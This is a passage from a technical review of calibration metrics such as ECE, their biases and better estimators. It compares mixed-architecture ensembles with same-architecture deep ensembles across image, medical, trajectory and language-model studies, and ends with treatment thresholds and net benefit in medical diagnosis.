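Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, adapt an earlier proof that no estimator of the squared calibration error works for every model and dataset. If a model's predicted probabilities cover some range around 0.5, every estimator has cases in which its average is wrong by about 0.125 or more, however large the test set. In these extreme cases, the true frequency jumps erratically between nearly identical probabilities. Ordinary classifiers are unlikely to behave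 like this, so good estimates are possible in practice, but they always rely on the assumption that the true frequency changes smoothly with the predicted probability.

### Different biases on the same test set

Bias would do little harm to a comparison if it were the same for both ensembles. However, it depends on which bins the predictions fall into, and averaging members that disagree moves predictions out of the top bin. Take two perfectly calibrated ensembles, each with an accuracy of 90% on 1,000 images:

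| Ensemble | Predictions at each confidence | Average measured ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Members mostly agree | 800 at 0.98, 200 at 0.58 | 0.9% |
| Members disagree more | 500 at 0.98, 200 at 0.90, 200 at 0.80, 100 at 0.70 | 1.4% |

The second ensemble has a higher measured ECE on average because its predictions are spread over more bins and fewer are near certainty. With 10,000 images, the average would be about 0.3% for the first ensemble and 0.4% for the second.

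Accuracy affects the bias too. Minderer and colleagues show in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the bias in a bin's squared gap is

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(C) - 2\,\text{Cov}(C, A)\bigr)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of predictions in the bin, $C$ is the confidence and $A$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. More accurate models tend to have less bias, partly because $A$ varies less when nearly all predictions are right. A diverse ensemble that gains accuracy can therefore have less bias for that reason and more because its predictions are more spread out.

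The bias also shrinks when a model is clearly miscalibrated. If the true accuracy of the 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 is 70%, the true gap is 0.10 and the average measured gap is 0.1005. Chance makes the measured gap too large about as often as too small, so these errors nearly cancel. ECE therefore exaggerates the error of a well-calibrated ensemble more than that of a badly calibrated one, which makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

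Wu and Gales reported ECEs between 0.85% and about 2% for recalibrated ensembles on CIFAR-100. Their better ensembles were about 83% accurate on 10,000 test images. A perfectly calibrated ensemble of that accuracy would have an average measured ECE of about 0.8% from sampling noise alone, if 60% of its predictions had a confidence of 0.98 and the rest were spread evenly over the next ten of 15 bins. Their lowest reported ECE may therefore be indistinguishable from perfect calibration, in which case ECE could not be used to detect any further improvement.

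### What ECE leaves out

ECE uses only the probability of the top class. A model might give many patients a probability of 0.6 for a benign growth, 0.3 for an inflammation and 0.1 for cancer. If 60% of them have a benign growth, 10% have an inflammation and 30% have cancer, the ECE is zero, but the predicted risk of cancer is a third of the true risk. Averaging can introduce or remove such errors without changing the ensemble's ECE.

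A low ECE also doesn't show that the predictions are useful. The random guesser described earlier is perfectly calibrated, and some recalibration methods have the same problem. The CalArena benchmark includes methods that sort predictions into bins and replace each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. Berta and colleagues found that these methods did well on 15-bin ECE but often had worse Brier scores than the original predictions. Giving every prediction in a bin the same probability discards information about which ones are more likely to be right.

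In image segmentation, where a model classifies every pixel, easy background pixels can dominate the ECE. Suppose a scan has a million pixels, of which 980,000 are background that the model classifies with perfect calibration. The other 20,000 surround a tumour and have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.6. The ECE near the tumour is 30%, but the ECE for the whole scan is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6%. Ensemble members usually agree on background and disagree at the edges of a structure, so an ensemble could greatly improve calibration at the edges with little effect on the ECE for the whole scan.

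*Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) notes that a 3D scan can contain more than 100 million voxels, most of them background, and recommends the average calibration error, which gives every bin equal weight. In its experiments on abdominal CT scans, a new training loss reduced this measure by 19% but did not significantly reduce ECE. Another solution is to leave out most of the background. *Neighbor-Aware Calibration of Segmentation Networks with Penalty-Based Constraints* (2024) measures calibration only on the structures of interest, and *CARD* (2026) includes a margin of about ten pixels around them. The margin is useful because a model can also be overconfident just outside the true edge.

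Pooling scans can also hide errors, because overconfidence on one scan can cancel underconfidence on another. In the study of average calibration error, the networks that outlined brain tumours had an error of 0.146 when the researchers computed it for each scan and then averaged, but only 0.060 when they pooled all scans into the same bins. On kidney scans, pooling reversed the ranking of two versions of the training loss. One had errors of 0.131 per scan and 0.046 pooled, and the other had 0.109 and 0.085. The researchers traced the unusual kidney results to scans without a cyst, one of the structures the networks had to outline.

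### Unstable rankings

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, showed that comparing ensembles without recalibrating them can give the wrong ranking. Giving each member of a ResNet-50 ensemble a differently cropped and flipped copy of every ImageNet test image raised accuracy but worsened NLL, so the plain ensemble looked better on NLL. Temperature scaling corrected the overall level of confidence with a single number, and the ensemble with the altered images then had the better NLL.

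They therefore recommend comparing ensembles by their NLL at the best temperature. To find that temperature without a separate held-out set, they split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on one half and compute the NLL on the other. They do this in both directions for five random splits and average the results.

Ashukha and colleagues also tested a calibration measure that covers all classes, ignores very small probabilities and uses equal-mass bins. Its ranking of ensembles on CIFAR-100 changed with the number of bins and with the cutoff for small probabilities. They conclude that ECE and similar measures are unreliable for comparing models, because the bias can differ between models.

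Ashukha and colleagues also offer a fairer way to compare ensembles of different sizes. For each method, they found the smallest deep ensemble with the same NLL, with both at their best temperature. Many popular methods that average dozens of predictions matched only a few independently trained networks. They did not test mixed architectures, but the same method would help interpret results like Wu and Gales's, where a mixture of 30 or 40 networks was compared with deep ensembles of ten.

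Tao and colleagues computed 102 calibration measures, 90 of them based on bins, for 117,702 small image networks. On CIFAR-10, the networks' ranking by ECE before temperature scaling had almost no correlation with their ranking afterwards. The ECE of unscaled models is therefore a poor guide to which will be better calibrated after scaling.

The number of bins had little effect on ECE before scaling but a large effect afterwards. Compared with 15 bins, the scaled networks' ECE roughly doubled with 100 bins and rose fivefold with 500, and the rankings with 100 and 500 bins were almost unrelated. If ECE were only chance variation, the square-root rule would predict increases by factors of 2.6 and 5.8, so much of the ECE that remained after scaling was probably bias.

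Minderer and colleagues found that changing the number of bins can reverse a conclusion. When they compared large ResNets on ImageNet after temperature scaling, the more accurate networks had lower ECEs with some numbers of bins and higher ECEs with others.

Some evidence also supports using ECE to rank models, despite its known flaws. Tao and colleagues found that it ranked their networks much as most other measures did, including NLL and the Brier score. Berta and colleagues ranked eight models on each tabular dataset by estimated calibration error. For two-class models, the usual ECE ranked them more accurately than the new V-ECE estimator, although V-ECE estimates the error itself better. If ECE overestimates every model's error by the same amount, the models' order does not change.

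These results apply best to models that differ a lot. Tao and colleagues' networks ranged from poor to good, and the tabular models included methods as different as logistic regression and neural networks. Two recalibrated ensembles with ECEs of 1.3% and 1.6% are harder to rank, because a small difference in bias can reverse their order.

### Better measures

A debiased estimator subtracts the part of the gap that chance would produce. For a bin with $n$ predictions, an average confidence of $c$ and an accuracy of $a$, it uses

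$$(c - a)^2 - \frac{a(1-a)}{n - 1}$$

If 84 of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 are right, the squared gap is 0.0016, and subtracting the correction of 0.0014 leaves about 0.0002. A bin with exactly 80 right gets a negative value, which offsets bins where chance produced a large gap. The result is a squared error, so it isn't comparable with the usual ECE.

Roelofs and colleagues found that this estimator, with equal-mass bins, had little bias for perfectly calibrated models. For realistic miscalibrated models, their own method did slightly better. It adds equal-mass bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, on the assumption that a reasonable model is right more often when it is more confident.

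Kernel estimators avoid bins by giving nearby predictions more weight than distant ones, but they have a mixed record. The one Roelofs and colleagues tested was the least biased for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most biased for realistic ones. In Berta and colleagues' tests of two-class models, a different kernel estimator typically gave estimates more than twice the true error. Huang and colleagues note that kernel estimators covering the full set of probabilities also need far more data as the number of classes grows.

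V-ECE uses separate data to find the direction of a model's errors and to measure their size. It splits the test set into five parts, trains a recalibration model on four of them, and uses that model on the fifth only to predict the direction of the error at each probability. Where the recalibration model predicts underconfidence, V-ECE averages the outcome minus the probability, and where it predicts overconfidence, the probability minus the outcome. For a perfectly calibrated model this average is zero apart from chance, because the other four parts can't help predict the direction of random errors. A wrong prediction of the direction lowers the estimate, so V-ECE tends to be too low. It can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which would show whether an ensemble has overshot.

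Chatterjee and Barber propose a simpler measure called rankECE. It sorts the predictions by probability, subtracts each probability from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and averages the products. Neighbouring predictions have nearly the same probability, so if the model is miscalibrated around that probability, both differences tend to have the same sign and their product is positive on average. If the model is calibrated, positive and negative products cancel.

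On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it needs no bins. But its guaranteed precision is weak. With 10,000 predictions, the estimate is guaranteed to lie within about 0.03 of its average 95% of the time, while a model that is off by two percentage points everywhere has a squared calibration error of only 0.0004. The estimate should typically be much closer to its average than the guarantee implies.

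Class-wise ECE computes the gaps separately for each class's probability and averages them over all the classes, so it would detect the underestimated cancer risk in the example above. It works less well with many classes, where most probabilities are close to zero. On a 120-class version of ImageNet, Tao and colleagues found a negative correlation between the rankings from class-wise ECE with equal-mass bins and those from more widely accepted measures. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists many more measures, so researchers should choose one before they see the results.

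Intervals over repeated training runs show whether a difference in ECE is larger than the variation between random starts, but they do not remove the bias in the ECE estimate, which is present in every run. To estimate this bias for a particular ensemble, one can keep its confidences, simulate each prediction as correct with probability equal to its confidence, and average the ECE over many simulations. This average is the ECE one would expect to measure if the ensemble were perfectly calibrated. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) instead uses a debiased estimator to build an interval for the squared calibration error.

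NLL and the Brier score need no bins, and their averages on a test set are unbiased, but they don't isolate calibration. Ashukha and colleagues found a correlation above 0.95 between accuracy and NLL at the best temperature, so a more accurate diverse ensemble will usually have a lower NLL even if it is no better calibrated. Reporting NLL both before and after temperature scaling is therefore useful. The drop measures the miscalibration that a single temperature can remove, and the remaining NLL shows which ensemble gives better probabilities once overall confidence is corrected.

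## Direct comparisons of mixed-architecture and same-architecture ensembles

In direct comparisons, mixed-architecture ensembles have usually matched or beaten deep ensembles on ECE, with an advantage ranging from nothing to 40% or more. In most of these comparisons, the two ensembles also differed in other ways, such as network size or how the researchers chose the members.

### Searching for members that work well together

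Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, ran the most detailed comparison. They used an automated search to choose the members' architectures, because the obvious shortcuts work badly. Optimizing each member separately tends to produce several near-copies of one good network, and picking architectures at random brings in weak ones. Their method has two steps:

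1. Train a pool of networks with varied architectures, each one separately.
2. Build the ensemble from the pool one network at a time, always adding the network that most lowers the ensemble's loss (NLL) on held-out validation images.

The second step can prefer a weaker network to a stronger one. Suppose the pool holds three networks and there are two validation images:

| Network | Probability of the true class, image 1 | Probability of the true class, image 2 | NLL alone | NLL when averaged with A |
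|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | – |
| B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The rule picks A first because A is the best single network. It then adds C, which lowers the NLL to 0.39. B is better than C on its own, but its predictions are uncertain on the same image as A's, and adding it would raise the NLL to 0.41.

The pool contains convolutional networks built by stacking copies of a small block called a cell. Architectures differ in the cell's operations, such as convolution or pooling, and in how those operations connect, which gives about 10¹⁸ possibilities. Zaidi and colleagues trained 400 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which took 267 GPU hours, and 200 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

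They filled the pool in two ways. The simpler one draws architectures at random. The other evolves a population of 50 networks. In each round, it uses the greedy rule to find ten networks that work well together, trains a slightly altered copy of one of them and drops the oldest network from the population. Every network trained goes into the pool. Evolution usually gave ensembles with a somewhat lower NLL than random drawing.

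The main baselines were deep ensembles, each built from one of three strong architectures. Two of the architectures, DARTS and AmoebaNet, came from earlier automated searches. The third was the best from a random search that trained as many networks as the new method did. All the ensembles used the same training routine and averaged their members' probabilities.

On CIFAR-10, the searched ensembles had ECEs up to 40% lower than the baselines. This was the largest difference across clean images and several levels of corruption, so the typical difference is smaller. At most levels, the searched ensembles were better calibrated than the deep ensembles or about equally well calibrated. Zaidi and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks without data augmentation, which probably left them overconfident. The extra disagreement between networks in the searched ensembles could have helped correct that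 overconfidence.

The advantage disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images in ten classes. The ten-member searched ensembles had an ECE of 0.4–0.5%, compared with 0.5–0.6% for the ten-member deep ensembles. With 10,000 test images and 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier of similar accuracy would have a measured ECE of about 0.5%, so none of these ensembles is clearly miscalibrated. The searched ensembles had slightly lower error rates, at 7.0–7.3% against 7.3–7.6%.

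### Disagreement and strength in the searched ensembles

Zaidi and colleagues measured disagreement between members in two 30-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 and divided it by the members' average error rate. The result was 94.6% for the searched ensemble and 76.7% for the deep ensemble. If the members were wrong on 12% of images, 94.6% would mean that two members gave different answers on about 11% of images.

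Another experiment, with ten members, also compares the strength of the members:

| Ensemble on CIFAR-10 | Disagreement ÷ error rate | Members' average NLL | Ensemble error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, best architecture from random search | 0.823 | 0.438 | 10.8 |
| Deep, DARTS architecture | 0.932 | 0.513 | 10.0 |
| Deep, AmoebaNet architecture | 0.947 | 0.552 | 9.7 |
| Searched, random pool | 0.948 | 0.485 | 9.4 |
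| Searched, evolved pool | 0.943 | 0.493 | 9.4 |

Among the deep ensembles, the one with the strongest members had the least disagreement between members and made the most errors. The searched ensembles had weaker members than that one but more disagreement, which supports the case for diversity. However, the members of the AmoebaNet ensemble disagreed as much as those of the searched ensembles, although they all shared one architecture, so mixing architectures is not the only way to get this much disagreement. The searched ensembles made fewer errors than the first ensemble because their members disagreed more, and fewer than the AmoebaNet ensemble because their members were stronger.

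To check whether the deep ensembles had just used the wrong architecture, Zaidi and colleagues turned to NAS-Bench-201, a public benchmark that provides trained networks for all 15,625 architectures in a smaller search space. They built a three-member deep ensemble from the architecture with the lowest validation loss in that space and compared it with searched ensembles of the same size.

On a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and 16 × 16 pixel images, the searched ensembles had clearly weaker members on average, but lower error (about 48% against 49.9%), NLL and ECE than the same-architecture ensembles. The test set had only 3,000 images, so sampling noise alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 2%. The searched ensembles also made fewer errors on CIFAR-100 (about 23.4% against 26.4%). On clean CIFAR-10 images, the deep ensemble of the best architecture had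 a lower error (7.2% against 7.6–7.7%).

### Limits of the search results

The searched ensembles had an advantage besides architecture, since the greedy rule chose their members from a large pool, while ordinary deep ensembles are built without selection. To test whether selection explained the gain, Zaidi and colleagues trained hundreds of copies of one architecture on Tiny ImageNet and applied the same greedy rule to them. Selection improved the deep ensembles, but at an equal budget of 400 networks, both kinds of searched ensemble still had a lower NLL than every deep ensemble with selection.

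This test is good evidence that varied architectures improve NLL, but Zaidi and colleagues report its results as NLL and error, not ECE. That matters because the greedy rule minimizes NLL on validation images, and NLL depends partly on calibration, so selection could correct an ensemble's confidence much as a fitted temperature does. Some of the 40% reduction in ECE may come from selection, and some might disappear if every ensemble had its own temperature.

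The results on corrupted images have a further limitation. For each level of corruption, Zaidi and colleagues selected a separate ensemble using validation images corrupted at the same level, but in real use people seldom know in advance how severe a shift will be. The validation images had four types of corruption, and the test images had fifteen different but related types. For example, the validation set included speckle noise and Gaussian blur, and the test set included Gaussian noise and defocus blur.

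The errors at the highest level of corruption on CIFAR-10 show how much this kind of selection can matter. The figures are for three-member ensembles from NAS-Bench-201:

| Ensemble | Use of corrupted validation images | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep, best architecture overall | None | 46.3 |
| Deep, architecture from random search | To choose the architecture | 37.1 |
| Searched | To choose the members | 32.5–33.0 |

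A deep ensemble whose architecture suited corrupted images had an error rate 9 percentage points lower than the deep ensemble of the best architecture overall. The searched ensembles lowered the error rate by about another 4 points. Mixing architectures could explain at most this second reduction, and part of it may come from choosing individual networks instead of one architecture.

Zaidi and colleagues also built an ensemble from a single architecture by varying the learning rate and regularization strength and applying the greedy rule. On clean CIFAR-100 images, its NLL was about as low as the evolved ensemble's, but on corrupted images the ensembles with varied architectures were substantially better.

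### Several good networks from one search

The second comparison is on medical image segmentation. U-Net, the standard design for this task, shrinks the image and then enlarges it again, with connections that carry fine detail from the shrinking layers to the enlarging ones. In *MRF-UNets*, Wang and Blaschko (2022) searched for better U-Nets by varying the width and filter size of the network's 26 layers, which allows about 4 × 10²³ combinations.

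Their method gives a score to every option in every layer and to pairs of options in connected layers. An architecture's total score is the sum of these, a structure known as a Markov random field. The method learns the scores while training one large network that contains all the options and shares its weights among them. Sharing weights saves a great deal of time but makes the ranking unreliable, so an architecture that ranks first in the shared network may not be the best one after separate training.

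Wang and Blaschko therefore use a technique called diverse M-best search to extract several good architectures that differ from one another:

1. Find the architecture with the highest total score.
2. Subtract a small penalty from the score of every option that this architecture uses.
3. Find the best architecture under the new scores, and repeat until there are enough.

In their main experiments, they extracted five architectures, with a penalty equal to one tenth of the range of scores in each layer. Suppose the scores in one layer range from 0 to 1.0, and the two best widths score 1.0 and 0.95. The first architecture uses the width that scores 1.0. The penalty then lowers that score to 0.90, so the second architecture uses the other width, unless the scores for pairs favour the first width. If the second-best width scored 0.6, the first width would still be the best choice for several rounds.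 The architectures therefore differ mainly in layers where the choice of width has little effect on the score.

On the satellite images of land use that Wang and Blaschko used for the search, the five architectures' predictions overlapped with the correct labels by 57.4%, 57.4%, 59.6%, 59.4% and 56.6%, in order of rank. Only the third and fourth beat the ordinary U-Net, which reached 58.4%.

They then compared an ensemble of different architectures with a deep ensemble on CHAOS, where networks outline the liver, kidneys and spleen in abdominal MRI scans. The ECE, or average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.687 ± 0.013% for the diverse ensemble and 0.709 ± 0.014% for the deep ensemble (± gives the standard deviation over five runs). The difference is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably larger than chance variation between training runs. But it is tiny in practical terms,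 at 0.022 percentage points or about 3% of the deep ensemble's ECE.

Wang and Blaschko devote only a short passage to this result, and they do not state:

- how many members each ensemble had (the five extracted architectures suggest five)
- which architecture the deep ensemble repeated
- how many bins they used, and whether background pixels counted
- how accurate the two ensembles were, or how well calibrated their members were
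- whether the ensembles were overconfident or underconfident, and whether anyone had recalibrated them.

The missing details make the cause of the difference unclear. If the deep ensemble repeated the ordinary U-Net, for example, the diverse ensemble might have done better because it contained better networks. Background pixels could also hide a larger difference at the edges of organs. The test data were a fifth of 20 scans, so they came from only four patients if the researchers split the data by patient. Testing on different patients could change a difference this small.

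### Comparisons with a stronger single network

Abe and colleagues (2022) studied a different question, although their findings seem to contradict these results. They asked whether ensembles cope better with distribution shift than a single network that does equally well on ordinary test images. Networks that perform better on the original test set generally also perform better on a shifted one, and the relationship is often close to a straight line. Abe and colleagues call a model effectively robust only if it performs better on shifted data than this line predicts.

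The following invented calibration errors show how both findings can be true:

| Model | Original images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single network | 5% | 15% |
| Deep ensemble | 4% | 13% |
| Mixed-architecture ensemble | 3% | 11% |
| Stronger single network | 3% | 11% |

The mixed-architecture ensemble beats the deep ensemble on both sets of images, so a comparison like Zaidi and colleagues' would come out in its favour. But the mixed ensemble is no better than the stronger single network, and all four models lie on the same line, so a study like Abe and colleagues' would show no extra robustness.

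To build mixed ensembles, Abe and colleagues took 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, and sorted them into bands by accuracy on the original test set. They formed each ensemble by drawing four networks at random from one band, so its members were about equally accurate but could differ in architecture and training. They tested the ensembles on several shifted datasets. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 contain new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. CINIC-10 has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but uses pictures from ImageNet. The other datasets contain artificially corrupted images.

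In these tests, mixed ensembles, deep ensembles and single networks followed the same trends for error, NLL, the Brier score and the squared version of ECE that Roelofs and colleagues used. Abe and colleagues preferred this version to standard ECE because a single network's ECE on the original images poorly predicted its ECE on shifted images, which left no clear line for comparison.

The evidence is weaker for calibration than for accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, a straight line explains about 79% of the variation in the squared measure. On ImageNet and ImageNetV2, it explains only 11%, because networks of different architectures fall into two separate groups. Abe and colleagues also found that ensembles had somewhat lower ECEs than comparable single networks on CIFAR-10.1, but the ECEs mostly overlapped on the other two pairs of datasets.

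They also examined why ensembles disagree more on shifted images. When they grouped images by the members' average uncertainty, the variance of the members' predictions within each group was nearly the same for original and shifted images. Shift raised disagreement because it made the individual networks less certain, not because the networks had a separate way of recognizing unfamiliar images. This test used only deep ensembles, so it does not show whether networks of different architectures behave the same way.

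As part of their evidence that a larger network can match an ensemble, Abe and colleagues compared four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet four times as wide. Both were 94.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, and their accuracies were 86.1% and 86.3% on CIFAR-10.1, a shifted test set. The two also tended to improve on a single ResNet-18 on the same images. The correlation between their gains in Brier score was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

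Supporters of mixed ensembles can reply that a team choosing between two ensembles needs to know which is better calibrated, and that the trend line does not give the team the stronger single network. Abe and colleagues accept that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. They also drew their mixed ensembles at random from networks within a range of accuracy, whereas Zaidi and colleagues chose members that complemented one another, which may produce more useful disagreement.

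Abe and colleagues' results suggest that a searched ensemble that does better on corrupted images may simply be a better model overall, and Zaidi and colleagues did not compare theirs with a larger single network. Zaidi and colleagues' results also can't show whether the searched ensembles were effectively robust, because they selected a different ensemble for each level of corruption. The errors they report for clean and corrupted images therefore belong to different ensembles. Placing an ensemble on Abe and colleagues' line would require testing the same ensemble on both kinds of images.

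### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In newer tests on ordinary images, good deep ensembles leave little room for improvement. For example, the deep ensemble that Zamyatin and colleagues trained in 2026 was already close to calibrated on clean CIFAR-10 images. It was far from calibrated on corrupted ones, where a better ensemble would be much easier to detect.

The largest reported advantage for varied members comes from a different kind of task, predicting where a vehicle on a German motorway will be over the next five seconds. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, compared a deep ensemble with a diverse ensemble of five networks that had small architectural differences, such as a wider encoder, more attention heads or a deeper decoder.

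ECE is defined differently in this task because the networks predict positions instead of classes. The spread of the members' predictions defines a region for each of 19 confidence levels, from 5% to 95%. If the forecasts are calibrated, the 50% region contains the vehicle's true position half the time. ECE is the average gap between the confidence level and the share of true positions inside the region.

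Chugh and Dorn report that the expected calibration error fell from 0.25 for identical networks to 0.08 for varied ones, and the average error in the predicted position fell from 0.65 to 0.58 metres. The regions that should have contained 95% of true positions contained 25.2% with identical networks and 42.4% with varied ones, so both ensembles were still very overconfident.

The reported ECEs are too low to be consistent with these shares. Regions for lower confidence levels lie inside the 95% region, so none of the varied ensemble's regions can contain more than 42.4% of the true positions. The gap between the confidence level and the share of true positions contained is therefore at least 0.476 at the 90% level and 0.426 at the 85% level. Averaged over all 19 levels, the ECE must be at least 0.16, twice the reported value. The same calculation gives an ECE of at least 0.27 for the identical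 networks, compared with the reported 0.25. The varied ensemble was probably better calibrated, since its regions contained many more of the true positions, but the size of the improvement in ECE is uncertain.

Chugh and Dorn point out that the varied members in this test differ in capacity as well as architecture, and most of the changes make the networks larger. The ensembles also expressed uncertainty only through disagreement among their members, so anything that made the members differ more would widen the regions and reduce overconfidence. A classifier's members already express uncertainty in their own probabilities, so a classifier ensemble has less to gain from disagreement.

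Large pretrained models can agree closely even if their architectures are very different. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* compares convolutional networks, transformers and foundation models, which learn from large general datasets before being adapted to a task. Any two of its six models gave the same answer on 95.4–97.8% of the brain tumour scans. A plain average of the six models' predictions had an ECE of 0.019, the best of all the methods tested, but it was no more accurate than the best single model. The researchers concluded that the models had little complementary information. Averaging can't lower confidence much when models disagree so little.

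Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested calibration under realistic shifts, such as a change of scanner or hospital population. They trained 420 models, both convolutional networks and transformers, on eight tasks. Ensembling improved calibration with every recalibration method they used, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models had the best results overall. Their main findings are about how to calibrate ensembles, not whether an ensemble's members should share an architecture.

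One of those findings was that recalibrating the members before averaging worked better on shifted images than recalibrating the average. This fits the earlier result that averaging calibrated members makes an ensemble underconfident. Shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so the two errors partly cancel. As this explanation predicts, Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images. By the same reasoning, a mixed-architecture ensemble of calibrated members could be worse calibrated than a deep ensemble on familiar images and better calibrated on shifted ones.

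Which kind of ensemble is better can also depend on the number of members. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* studies ensembles whose members receive different inputs, which involve the same trade-off between strength and variety. In one test, one kind of network was trained on 95% of the CIFAR-100 training images and the other on only 5%. Two networks of the stronger kind were more accurate than a mixed pair. With four or more networks, mixed ensembles were more accurate, probably because further copies of the strong network added little that was new. These results are for accuracy, not ECE.

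### Language models

Research on language models covers both kinds of ensemble, but mostly in separate experiments. *Learning LLM Preference over Intra-Dialogue Pairs* (2025) combined predictions from the same model and prompt, and the ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.17 as the number of predictions rose from 1 to 30. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) describes a system that learns from the agreement between several different language models how likely each answer is to be right. The system's probabilities were better calibrated than the models' own confidence. However, it trains on labelled examples, so it recalibrates the models as well as combining them, and the improvement may not come from the differences between the models.

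*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) studies ensembles of models that differ only in their random initialization, as well as ensembles that pair models with different training or architectures, such as Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models of similar size. Its main measure is spread, another name for the Jensen gap for NLL. The study was not designed to compare the two kinds of ensemble on ECE.

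Their results do suggest how mixing would affect calibration. They found that language models are already well calibrated when predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Recalibrating 45 models lowered their NLL by less than 0.34%. The earlier argument that an ensemble of calibrated members is underconfident therefore applies to them. With NLL in place of the Brier score, the size of the underconfidence is the spread plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the members:

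**entropy of the ensemble − NLL of the ensemble = spread + divergence**

For example, if the members' NLL and entropy are both 1.00, and the spread and divergence are both 0.03, the ensemble has an NLL of 0.97 and an entropy of 1.03. A more diverse ensemble would have a larger spread and divergence, so it would predict better but be more underconfident.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that spread, the disagreement between ensemble members, falls by about 24–37% for each tenfold increase in parameters, depending on the model family. The error that members share falls faster, so ensembling recovers a growing part of the remaining error. As scale increased, ensembles also became more competitive with a single larger model that had the same total number of parameters. These findings weaken the case for applying Abe and colleagues' results on image networks to large language models.

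The more training models share before they separate, the less they disagree. Lightly adapted copies of one pretrained model should therefore add little diversity to an ensemble. Combining models that different teams trained separately easily avoids this problem, but it also changes the members' accuracy and calibration.

### Results side by side

The ECEs in this table are in percent. They are comparable only within a row, because the tasks and the ways of computing ECE vary between rows.

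| Study | Task | Members | ECE, same architecture | ECE, mixed architectures | Confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaidi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, clean and corrupted images | Mixed members chosen from a pool of 400 | Baseline | Up to 40% lower | Greedy selection, partly on corrupted images; no temperature scaling |
| Zaidi and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 10 each | 0.5–0.6 | 0.4–0.5 | Difference within sampling noise |
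| Wu and Gales | CIFAR-100, after fitting one temperature | 10 same, 30 mixed | 1.56–1.83 | 1.32 | Three times as many networks in the mixture |
| Wang and Blaschko | Organs on abdominal MRI | Not stated | 0.709 | 0.687 | Strength of the members and treatment of background not stated |
| Abe and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, original and shifted images | 4 each | Mostly overlaps with single networks | Mostly overlaps with single networks | Tests robustness against single networks, not one ensemble against the other |
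| Chugh and Dorn | Vehicle positions | 5 mixed | 25 | 8 | Members differ in size; ECEs conflict with the reported coverage |

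## Calibrated probabilities in medical diagnosis

Doctors decide whether to treat by weighing a patient's risk against the harm of needless treatment, so a miscalibrated probability can lead to the wrong decision. In medical studies, the averaged predictions of different models were usually better calibrated than those of the typical individual model. But a single strong model often did about as well, and averaging did not remove errors that all the models shared.

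### The treatment threshold

Suppose a model labels two patients "no blood clot", one with a clot probability of 1% and the other with 40%. A doctor might send the first patient home and order a scan for the second. The right action also depends on the available options, since a 40% risk may justify a scan but not a dangerous operation.

Let $B$ be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and $H$ the harm of treating one who doesn't. If the patient's risk is $p$, treatment brings an expected benefit of $pB$ and an expected harm of $(1-p)H$. Treatment is worthwhile if the benefit is larger:

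$$pB > (1-p)H \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it in the same way. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. A threshold of 5% means that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating a healthy patient. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. With a probability, each patient and doctor can apply their own threshold instead of the single one that a label applies to everyone.

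The rule works only if the probability is right. If a treatment helps a sick patient nine times as much as it harms a healthy one, the threshold is 10%. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 6% each, but 12% of them have the disease. A doctor who follows the model treats none of them. With the correct risk of 12%, the doctor would have treated all 1,000. The 120 sick patients would have gained nine units each and the 880 healthy ones would have lost one each, a net gain of 1,080 − 880 = 200 units.

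If the model had predicted 18%, its error would have been just as large, but the doctor would still have treated everyone, because a calibration error changes a decision only if it moves the predicted risk across the treatment threshold.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit measures how good a model's decisions are at a given threshold $p_t$. It counts the sick patients treated (true positives, TP) and subtracts the healthy patients treated (false positives, FP), weighted by their relative harm:

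$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

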